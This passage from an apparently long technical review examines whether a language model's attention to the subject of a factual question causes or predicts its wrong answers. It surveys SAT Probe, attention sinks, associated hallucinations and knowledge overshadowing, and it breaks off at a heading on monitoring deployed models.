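None of these studies changes only the attention weights of a fine-tuned model. Dang and colleagues constrain attention outputs during training, and Kaplan and colleagues neither measure nor change attention weights. The attention transplant suggested for the PopQA-Controlled models would also work here, with a model trained only on known facts as the healthy model and one trained on new facts as the damaged model.

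The experimenters could also run the transplant in reverse, giving the damaged model's attention weights to the healthy one. In both directions, the receiving model would keep its own MLP layers.

| Replacement | If lost attention is the cause | If damaged content is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy weights in the damaged model | Most of the accuracy returns | Little changes |
| Damaged weights in the healthy model | Accuracy falls sharply | Little changes |

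Attention to the subject might also fall because interference has moved the subject's vector. Using the healthy model's attention weights would then restore some of the answers, even though the original fault was in the vector. Experimenters could check for this by copying the subject's vector from the healthy model into the damaged one at a middle layer and letting the damaged model compute its own attention from there. If both attention and accuracy recovered, the change in the vector would have come before the loss of attention.

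A stricter version would hold attention fixed throughout fine-tuning. For each training question, the model would use the attention weights it had before it saw any new facts, while its MLP layers could still learn. Zucchet and colleagues have already trained models with attention patterns copied from another model, so the method exists. If the model learned the new facts and still lost about 15 points on the held-out ones, that would show that the damage doesn't require a change in attention. The experiment should include a training set in which some relation has no known facts, because Dang and colleagues found the largest falls in both attention and accuracy in that case.

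## How well does attention to the subject predict a wrong answer?

Even if lost attention doesn't cause the errors that follow fine-tuning, weak attention to the subject could still predict which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ordinary factual questions with a simple classifier called SAT Probe.

### How SAT Probe works

The name comes from "constraint satisfaction". The paper treats a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. A question about the year Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, the player's name, which is the subject. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two.

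Someone first marks the subject's tokens in the prompt. The model then processes the prompt, and for every head in every layer the researchers record

A = the largest attention weight from the last position to any subject token

They take the largest weight because the last token of a name isn't always the most informative one. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

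Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every question yields 1,024 of these numbers. The 70-billion-parameter version yields 5,120. Logistic regression combines them into an estimate:

P(answer is right) = σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly, then test the probe on other questions. Suppose a model had only two heads, with fitted weights of 4 and 2 and a constant of −1.5. If the heads' attention weights on the subject were 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted chance of a right answer would be 79%. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1, it would be 38%.

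A fitted weight can also be negative, and then more attention from that head lowers the predicted chance of a right answer. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that more attention to the subject goes with more right answers. The same paper has separate evidence for that, since accuracy on birth-year questions rose with the total attention contribution from the player's name.

The method assumes that someone knows which tokens to mark as the subject, which is easy with a fixed template but harder in ordinary text. In one example from *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, annotators marked "World Serpent" as the subject, but the model's attention heads attended to "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature in the same passage.

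### Results on ten sets of questions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues assembled ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts and used them to test Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Seven datasets have one constraint per question, and three have two. The largest asks for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. They compared SAT Probe with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and with a probe that used both. For four datasets, they also tried predicting errors from the subject's popularity. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

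| Question | Attention | Confidence | Both | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 | – |
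| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | – |
| Book by author and year | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | – |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | – |
| Word by first and last letter | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |

On questions with one constraint, attention usually predicted errors a little less well than confidence, scoring lower in 14 of the 21 combinations of dataset and model, higher in six and the same in one. On questions with two constraints, attention scored higher in six of nine. The combined probe did at least as well as either alone in 26 of the 30 cases, so attention and confidence evidently miss different errors. In some cases the model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer while attending very little to the subject.

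An AUROC of 0.81 still leaves many errors undetected. Llama-2-70B gave the wrong birth year for 34% of the basketball players. Among the fifth of its answers that SAT Probe rated most reliable, 6% were wrong, compared with 73% of the fifth it rated least reliable. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with errors in 1% of the top fifth and 88% of the bottom fifth.

Attention outperformed confidence at predicting wrong answers most on questions about mother tongue and citizenship, which a model can often answer by guessing from how a person's name looks. These questions come from CounterFact, the collection in which Saynova and colleagues found many answers that needed no recall. The probe may therefore have learned which kinds of names, such as French ones, the model tends to answer correctly for, rather than whether the model had retrieved a fact. This is a reason to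 be suspicious of the AUROC of 0.98, which was measured on fewer than a thousand questions.

*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a check for such cases. It compares a detector with a baseline that uses only the text, and treats a high score as a possible artefact if the detector beats the baseline by less than 0.05. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not include a text-only baseline, though popularity serves a similar purpose for four of their datasets.

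A single probe trained on all seven single-constraint datasets did nearly as well as the separate probes in the two smaller models. In Llama-2-70B, its AUROC was 0.69 for songs and 0.71 for football teams, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for the separate probes. The heads whose attention predicts errors may therefore differ more between relations in the largest model.

### Separate conditions and early warnings

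When a question has two constraints, SAT Probe estimates the chance that the answer satisfies each one and multiplies the results. If the estimates are 0.9 for a book's author and 0.5 for its year, the chance that both are right is 0.45. The two estimates also indicate which constraint the answer is more likely to violate, which the model's confidence can't do because it is a single number for the whole answer.

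The separate estimates have AUROCs ranging from 0.60 to 0.93. In Llama-2-13B, the probe predicted very well whether a word would start with the right letter (0.93) but poorly whether it would end with the right one (0.61). The model computes the first token of its answer at the position where the probe measures attention, and that token determines the first letter but often not the last.

The probe can also predict errors before the model has finished its computation. With attention weights from only the lower half of the layers, it was almost as accurate on most datasets for the two smaller models. It lost slightly more accuracy for Llama-2-70B, because that model's later layers add more information. A system could stop halfway when an error looks likely, saving about half of the computing time on those questions, and decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model.

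The probe's early warning is useful, but it makes the errors harder to explain. In experiments by Geva and colleagues and by Agarwal, the subject's information reached the last position mainly in the middle-to-upper layers. If the same is true of Llama-2-7B, the probe can predict many errors before most of that information has arrived. It may be detecting how familiar the subject is to the model rather than a failure to retrieve the fact.

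### Popularity as a rival explanation

Models know more about famous subjects and also attend to them more, so attention could predict errors only because it indicates how famous the subject is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by counting its site links on Wikidata, which are links to pages such as Wikipedia articles in different languages. Michael Jordan has more than 90 of these links, while many professional players have fewer than 10.

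A linear model was fitted to predict popularity from attention weights alone, using half of a set of 4,022 basketball players with at least 15 links each. On the other half, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for all three Llama-2 models. This test covered only basketball players.

SAT Probe predicted errors better than this measure of popularity in all 12 comparisons, which suggests that attention carries information that popularity does not. Its lead was between 0.11 and 0.18 for films and songs, but for football teams it shrank from 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the largest. The shared probe did worse than popularity on football teams in Llama-2-70B (0.71 against 0.76).

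So attention weights contain information about errors that a count of site links lacks, but that information might still be about popularity. Site links are only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in the training text. Attention might track that frequency more closely, in which case the probe would beat the baseline even if it measured only familiarity. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe can fit more than a thousand weights while the baseline uses one number.

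A better test would compare right and wrong answers for which both the subject and the fact appeared equally often in the training data. Researchers could do this with Olmo, whose training data is public. If attention still predicted errors in this test, popularity could not explain the result.

Cheang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two newer models, using monthly page views as the measure of popularity. For wrong answers that depended little on the subject, a probe of attention weights reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama-3-8B and 0.87 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.87 and 0.84 for popularity. A probe of the model's internal vector at the last position scored higher, at 0.93 and 0.92. All three methods did much worse on wrong answers that depended strongly on the subject.

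### Does attention explain an answer?

Even if attention predicted errors perfectly, that would not show that the model used the words it attended to. Researchers debated whether attention explains predictions before large language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if it does, words with high attention weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and a very different set of attention weights should change the prediction.

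The tests mainly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions before a single attention step combines the results. In these networks, the attention on a word correlated only weakly with how sensitive the prediction was to that word. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention step.

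Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste" and gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the estimate was still 1%. Anyone who looked only at the altered weights would have attributed the prediction to the wrong words.

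Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion from the altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights separately for each text, so they had not found a working model that attends to different words and gives the same answers. A prediction can also have several valid explanations, since many sets of weights can reduce a review of about 179 tokens to the same number.

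Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they forced the network to weight every word equally, its F1 score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the attention weights there could prove little. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention weights could not differ as much as when the researchers altered them one text at a time. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, the researchers used them to guide a simple network that processed each word alone. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. On one of the four datasets, which concerned types of anaemia, the new weights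 did as well as the originals.

Neither paper tested a large transformer, where attention operates in dozens of layers and each layer's vectors already mix information from several words. Correlations were lower in recurrent networks than in simpler networks, which suggests that such mixing makes attention harder to interpret.

This dispute has little effect on SAT Probe's use as a predictor, because prediction requires only a stable correlation between attention and accuracy. The dispute matters for the further claim that the model was wrong because it attended too little to the subject.

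### Content and attention sinks

Attention weights also leave out the content that a head moves. Cunningham and Muça Cirone identified important tokens better when they accounted for this content, which would suggest that SAT Probe should work better with attention contributions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the probe the length of each head's contribution from the subject instead of its attention weight. The results hardly changed. On single-constraint questions, contributions scored higher in 8 of 21 cases, attention weights scored higher in 2, and the rest were ties. On questions with two constraints, attention weights scored higher in 7 of 9. One possible reason is that the probe fits a separate coefficient to every head. If a head moves content of similar length from most names, its coefficient can account for that length. Raw attention weights can therefore be good enough to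 predict errors in a fixed set of questions and still be misleading about which tokens determined an answer.

The length of a contribution may also be a poor measure when a head attends to an attention sink, such as the first token of the prompt. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the content of sink tokens tends to point in the opposite direction from the content of other tokens. A head that attends strongly to a sink therefore cancels part of what it gathers from other tokens, so its output is small. When a head attends weakly to the subject because most of its attention goes to a sink, the head may be nearly inactive, and the model's answer must come from other heads or from MLP layers.

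Sinks can themselves help predict errors. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define a token's sink score in one head as

sink score = total attention weight the token receives ÷ number of tokens after it

Their detector, SinkProbe, uses logistic regression to combine the highest few scores from every head, so nobody has to mark a subject. The researchers tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On two collections of short factual questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to about 0.88. Across all seven datasets, which also include mathematics problems and reading comprehension, it was the best of seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 pairings of model and dataset, usually by a small margin.

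Binkowski and colleagues also showed that several earlier detectors depend on sinks indirectly. One uses quantities that equal a token's sink score minus the attention the token gives to itself. They didn't test SAT Probe, but it likely has the same dependence, because attention that goes to a sink can't go to the subject. Low attention to the subject may therefore partly be a sign of a strong sink. The two methods need a comparison on the same questions, with SinkProbe restricted to the prompt. The published version also uses the tokens of the finished answer, which often include the sinks ranked third or lower.

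The sinks that helped most with detection tended to have unusually long value vectors for sinks, so they could change a head's output substantially. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that attention moves from the input to a few such tokens when a model makes something up, but they note that their evidence is only correlational. Nobody has yet changed the sinks to test whether the errors change too.

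### Information that passes through other words

SAT Probe measures only the attention directly from the last position to the subject. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, examined what the other words in the prompt contribute. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts that state a name and then ask for it, using 100 names in five templates. For example, a prompt says that Einstein is a friend and asks for the friend's name. This task requires copying the name from the prompt rather than recalling it from the weights.

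In one experiment, the last position could attend to every token, but the words around the name could not attend to the name. The experiment left all the other attention weights unchanged, unlike ordinary attention knockout. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". It also gave many wrong answers in two of the templates. When asked to pick the person from a list with "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute", it answered "Mouse".

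In those two templates, the last position's own attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored it to its original level, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. The work on fine-tuning lacks this type of intervention. The result shows that a loss of attention can cause a wrong answer, at least when the answer is already in the prompt. The loss can also start at other positions, since the earlier intervention had changed only what the surrounding words could attend to.

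The researchers then reversed the block, so that the surrounding words could attend to the name but the last position couldn't. If those words had stored the name and passed it on, the model should still have answered correctly some of the time, but nearly all of its answers were wrong. The surrounding words therefore mostly guided attention to the name without carrying it.

Describing Einstein as "a physicist" in the prompt was an exception. The model then gave the right name more often, although most of its answers were still wrong. The description could not have given the name away, since it fits Newton equally well. False descriptions didn't help, and neither did "a human", which is true but too general. A true and closely associated description can apparently store some information about which person it refers to.

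Recall may depend more on such indirect routes than copying does. Hochman and colleagues found that recall often failed when information could pass from the subject to later tokens only at the end of the subject's processing. Later tokens also don't need to hold the exact name, only the attribute the question asks for. SAT Probe can miss information that arrives this way, so low attention to the subject doesn't prove that the model answered without using the subject.

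### Newer models and other tasks

The correlation holds in several newer models. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compared correct and incorrect runs in six models, including Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Llama. Attention to the words that determine the right answer was consistently higher in the correct runs, with a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.43 at the layer where the difference was largest. The paper does not claim that the higher attention caused the correct answers.

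Other attention patterns differ between model families. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B spread their attention more widely when they gave made-up answers, while Phi-4 showed little or no difference. In many heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended more to themselves during made-up answers, but this didn't happen in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. We therefore shouldn't expect a probe fitted to one model to work on another. The paper did not measure attention to a marked subject, so it doesn't show whether SAT Probe would fail on Phi-4 or Qwen3-32B.

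The correlation can also reverse when the important words are a false statement in the prompt. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models questions such as whether a user believes a claim the user has just said they believe. When the claim was false, all ten models attended to it more on the questions they got wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after controlling for the claim's length. The model has to report the belief whether or not it is true, so close attention to the claim may cause the wrong answers.

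*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested models on instructions not to use a particular word. Attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed, with an average weight of 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it didn't.

Averaging attention over layers can also hide differences that go in opposite directions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied requests containing a false claim that the model should correct. In layers 3 to 11, attention to the claim when the model failed to correct it was about 0.6 times the level when it succeeded, but in layers 19 to 27 it was 2 to 2.3 times that level. SAT Probe can handle such a reversal because it fits each head separately.

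## Which wrong answers come with strong attention to the subject?

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is still using the subject of the sentence. Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so many texts mention the two together, and the model has learned a real connection between them. That connection would give the right answer to a question about where Obama taught law, but he was born in Honolulu. Checking for weak attention to the subject can't detect this kind of error, because the error depends on information from the subject's name.

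### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Recall can fail early, when the early MLP layers add too little to the subject's vector, or later, when attention heads pick the wrong attribute from a vector that contains the right one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, call the early failure an enrichment hallucination and the later one an extraction hallucination.

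They started from about 80,000 fill-in prompts, each with a single right answer. For every wrong answer, they took the MLP output at the subject's last token in each layer and used it to rank the vocabulary. If the right answer reached the top 1% in any layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they counted the error as an extraction hallucination. Otherwise, they counted it as an enrichment hallucination.

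| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment share of errors | Extraction share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The top 1% test is easy to pass. If GPT-J's 28 layers ranked tokens randomly and independently, a given token would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 25% of the time. Real layers' rankings are neither random nor independent, but some of GPT-J's extraction hallucinations may be cases where the model had little stored about the answer.

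An intervention by Yu and colleagues supports the division between enrichment and extraction hallucinations. They added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer to its wrong one, then exchanged single vectors between the noisy run and the original. Enrichment hallucinations depended most on lower MLP layers at the subject, and extraction hallucinations depended most on upper attention layers at the last position. Noise also corrected extraction hallucinations much more often than enrichment hallucinations (55% of the noise samples, compared with 14%).

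In extraction hallucinations, the subject was strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one (1.69 against 1.17, measured by how well the input vectors of subject and answer match). In enrichment hallucinations, both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). It is unclear how confidence differs between the two types. The paper describes the model as less certain in enrichment hallucinations, but its entropy figures suggest the model was slightly more certain.

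Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace would probably count as an extraction hallucination, but the category doesn't imply strong attention to the subject. A head might attend strongly to the name but extract the wrong attribute. Or, as Ghosal and colleagues propose, it might attend so little to the name that the model gives a common answer instead. Yu and colleagues did not block attention to the subject, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

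### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues, who first posted their study in October 2025, used this kind of blocking to sort errors. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions in all, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. They left out relations such as citizenship, because a model can often guess the answer from a name.

An error counts as dependent on the subject, and is called an associated hallucination, if blocking the subject shifts the output by more than the average for correct answers. All other errors are unassociated hallucinations. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the shift; it is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

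| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations therefore made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The researchers trained separate detectors for each type, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The attention detector works much like SAT Probe. The table gives the AUROC for telling each type of error from correct answers.

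| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 or 0.89 | 0.57 or 0.59 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 or 0.81 | 0.52 or 0.57 |
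| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Four Mistral cells have two values because the paper reports different figures in different places, possibly after mixing up two rows, but the attention figures are consistent. On Mistral's associated hallucinations, the 95% interval for the attention detector is 0.50 to 0.67, so the detector may be no better than guessing.

Even the best signal, the vector at the last position, would be hard to use for detecting associated hallucinations. At a middle setting on Llama, it detected 87% of unassociated hallucinations and correctly classified 93% of the right answers. With associated hallucinations, it detected 60% and correctly classified 68% of the right answers.

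### How much of the result the sorting builds in

The attention detector did poorly partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They labeled an error an associated hallucination when it depended on attention to the subject more than the average correct answer does. A detector that looks for weak dependence on the subject was almost bound to miss these errors and catch the others. They acknowledge this when they compare how much information flows from the subject, and they offer several checks that don't rely on blocking attention.

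One check is to damage the subject's own vectors instead. This changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated hallucinations. The check is only partly independent of the attention evidence, because damaging a vector also changes the information available to attention.

The length of the subject's vectors is better evidence. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama, these vectors were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations. The sorting had evidently picked out subjects that the model represents more strongly, which a flaw in the blocking test alone would not explain.

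In the early layers, the vectors at the last position were very similar from one prompt to the next, whatever the type of answer. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. We would also expect this higher similarity if little information about the person had reached the last position and the shared wording of the prompts still dominated.

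The detectors based on the answer's probability and the subject's popularity also did little better than chance at separating associated hallucinations from correct answers, even though they don't measure attention. They worked well on unassociated hallucinations.

None of these checks shows whether the model used stored facts about the subject or only the form of the name. The questions were harder to answer from a name than questions about citizenship, but someone with a Swedish name is still more likely to have a father with a Swedish name. The best reason to think that stored associations cause most associated hallucinations is that these hallucinations mostly concern well-known people, who appear often in the model's training data.

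### More popular subjects, weaker detection

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular.

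A weighted average illustrates what this could do to a detector. If the right answers stay the same, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two types, weighted by their shares:

AUROC = (1 − q) × 0.92 + q × 0.58

Here q is the share of errors that are associated hallucinations. The result is 0.92 with the share from the least popular group, 0.87 with Llama's overall share of 16%, and 0.82 with the share from the most popular group. It falls because more of the errors are of the type the detector misses, even though the detector is the same.

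This is an illustration, not a measured result. The values 0.92 and 0.58 come from two probes that Cheang and colleagues trained separately, and a single probe might not reach both. When they trained detectors on a mixture of errors, scores on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The tests behind 0.92 and 0.58 also pooled people of all levels of fame. Among famous people alone, a detector could not use obscurity as a clue, so the real decline could be steeper.

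### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions that it would otherwise answer wrongly. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. They trained a second version to refuse associated hallucinations instead, and tested each version on 200 new questions of each type.

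The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations. The 28% is close to its refusal rate on questions that the original model had answered correctly, which was 29.5%.

Training directly on associated hallucinations hardly helped. The model trained this way refused 33% of new questions of the same type and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues explain that refusal training needs a common pattern, which associated hallucinations lack because each reflects information about a particular person. But the models were trained for only one pass through a small training set, so longer training might have worked better.

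### Knowledge overshadowing

Sometimes one part of a question so dominates the answer that the model neglects another part. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) gives this a simple definition. If a prompt contains conditions A and B, then A overshadows B when

P(answer | A, B) ≈ P(answer | A)

so that the answers are about as likely as they would be without B. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". A chat model from the Qwen family, asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian.

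Either the subject or the rest of the question can overshadow the other. When a model answers "actor" to a question about a botanist, the rest of the question has overshadowed the subject, and attention to the subject may be weak. In the Obama example, the subject has overshadowed "was born". A detector that checks attention to the subject would miss this error because the neglected words are elsewhere in the prompt.

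To find out when overshadowing happens, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements that were all true by construction. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one group was more frequent than the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the frequent group's answer to a prompt from the rare group, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was right. This relative error rate, R, followed

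R = α × log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio between the two groups' frequencies and α and P₀ are constants. Going from 5 times as frequent to 10 times therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 50 times to 100.

The error rate rose in the same way with the ratio of the prompt's length to the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is one of seven tokens, so the ratio is 7. The formulas fitted to the artificial data also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%.

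Errors also rose with model size, which is harder to reconcile with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that larger models made better use of their own knowledge when it conflicted with surface cues. Random strings of tokens give a model little to learn except frequencies, so the effect of size may not carry over to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues give only a few example prompts for large commercial models. GPT-4o, for instance, put the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was alive at zero when the question was short, but at 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

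Their remedy, CoDA, needs no training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find one whose removal makes too little difference, and then scores each possible next token by

score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt without the word)

This favours tokens that the neglected word makes more likely. On questions about time, Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method can amplify a neglected condition only if the word still affects the model's output.

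Part of a name can also lead a model to the wrong person. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) describe a question about Elon Ganor in which "Elon" and "tech" led a model to the more famous Elon Musk. In such a case, the model could attend strongly to the subject's tokens and still have the wrong person. Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.86 between hallucination rates and a measure of how strongly a model's internal associations favour the correct reading. Some correlation is expected, since the measure compares correct associations with misleading ones.

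### Strong associations and other detectors

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a finding similar to Cheang and colleagues' main one by controlling the associations directly, so that finding doesn't depend on sorting errors by attention. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small models on half of the people and tried to detect made-up answers using the models' confidence, an attention score and a probe of the models' internal values.

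Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but all of them performed much worse as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Refusal training also worked less well with stronger associations. Models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

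These models were using how a surname looks, not stored facts about the person, so a detector may fail even when the model has no facts about the subject. The actors' names planted in film reviews had a similar effect. The attention heads responsible attended more to the name when it misled the model.

For real questions, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated how strongly the entities in the question and answer were associated by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector became less accurate as this overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap.

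GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also answered more consistently and rated their own confidence higher when the overlap was greater. This is weaker evidence, because greater overlap probably also goes with more right answers, and a model should be more confident about those.

Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of model, that confidence can't reveal such guesses. In their example, points in one region have the label +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, so the best prediction there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that generalises well will predict about 0.98 for both new and previously seen points in that region, and any confidence threshold below that accepts both. The theorem concerns telling stored examples from unseen ones, which is different from telling right answers from wrong ones, since the guess about a new point would be right 99% of the time.

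### Confident errors despite knowledge

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied confident wrong answers that were not due to the model having learned a falsehood. They kept only questions that a model got right in six out of six attempts. They then placed extra text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for questions that the model now got wrong with high confidence.

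The tests covered Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. An answer counted as confident if its confidence score was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Among errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, 10% to 40% were confident, depending on the model and the measure of confidence.

The second version of the extra text is less convincing because some of the model's mistakes may come from playing a role. The text describes two students, Alice and Bob, and the model answers as Bob, who is weaker and needs only to pass a test. But the child's request doesn't hint that the model should make mistakes, and the two versions produced confident errors on many of the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the overlap (questions in both sets divided by questions in either) was 27%, compared with under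 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Simhi and colleagues found that three methods for abstaining when confidence is low missed a substantial share of these errors. The problem was worse in instruction-tuned models. In one setting, Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own. *HACK* (2025) also sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one.

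Neither study shows whether these errors involve strong attention to the subject. The added text might draw attention away from the name, or the model might attend to the name as usual but choose the wrong attribute. Running Cheang and colleagues' blocking test on the same question with and without the added text would help settle this.

Newer models often store a fact but fail to recall it. Google Research found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test, but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer. Reasoning before answering reduced the failures to 11% or 12%.

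Most failures to recall a stored fact are probably not associated hallucinations. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Failures to recall are therefore most common for obscure subjects, whereas associated hallucinations are most common for famous ones. So a model can have the right answer stored whether its attention to the subject is weak or strong.

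Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for errors that no rewording corrects and that never come with an expression of doubt. They tested how well existing methods handle these errors. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of these errors on average, but only 31% of the questions on which the model did express doubt. These errors were rare, and the detectors' results varied widely.

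Detectors that read the model's internal values, including SinkProbe, did best on errors that persist through every rewording. Such errors could come from a strong false association or from a fact the model never stored. Kim and colleagues did not measure attention to the subject, so these detectors' advantage may come mostly from errors caused by missing facts, which Cheang and colleagues' probes also detected well.

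## Could attention to the subject be used to monitor a deployed model?

A monitor checks a model's answers while people are using it and flags any that look wrong. The system can then search the web, pass the question to a larger model or decline to answer. A monitor based on attention to the subject would need access to the model's internal values and a way to find the subject's tokens automatically. It would also need an alarm threshold that works on new topics, and it would have to use little compute and avoid raising too many false alarms. The original tests of SAT Probe avoided most of these problems because the researchers ran open models on fixed templates, marked the subjects themselves and knew the right answers.

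### Access, subjects and thresholds

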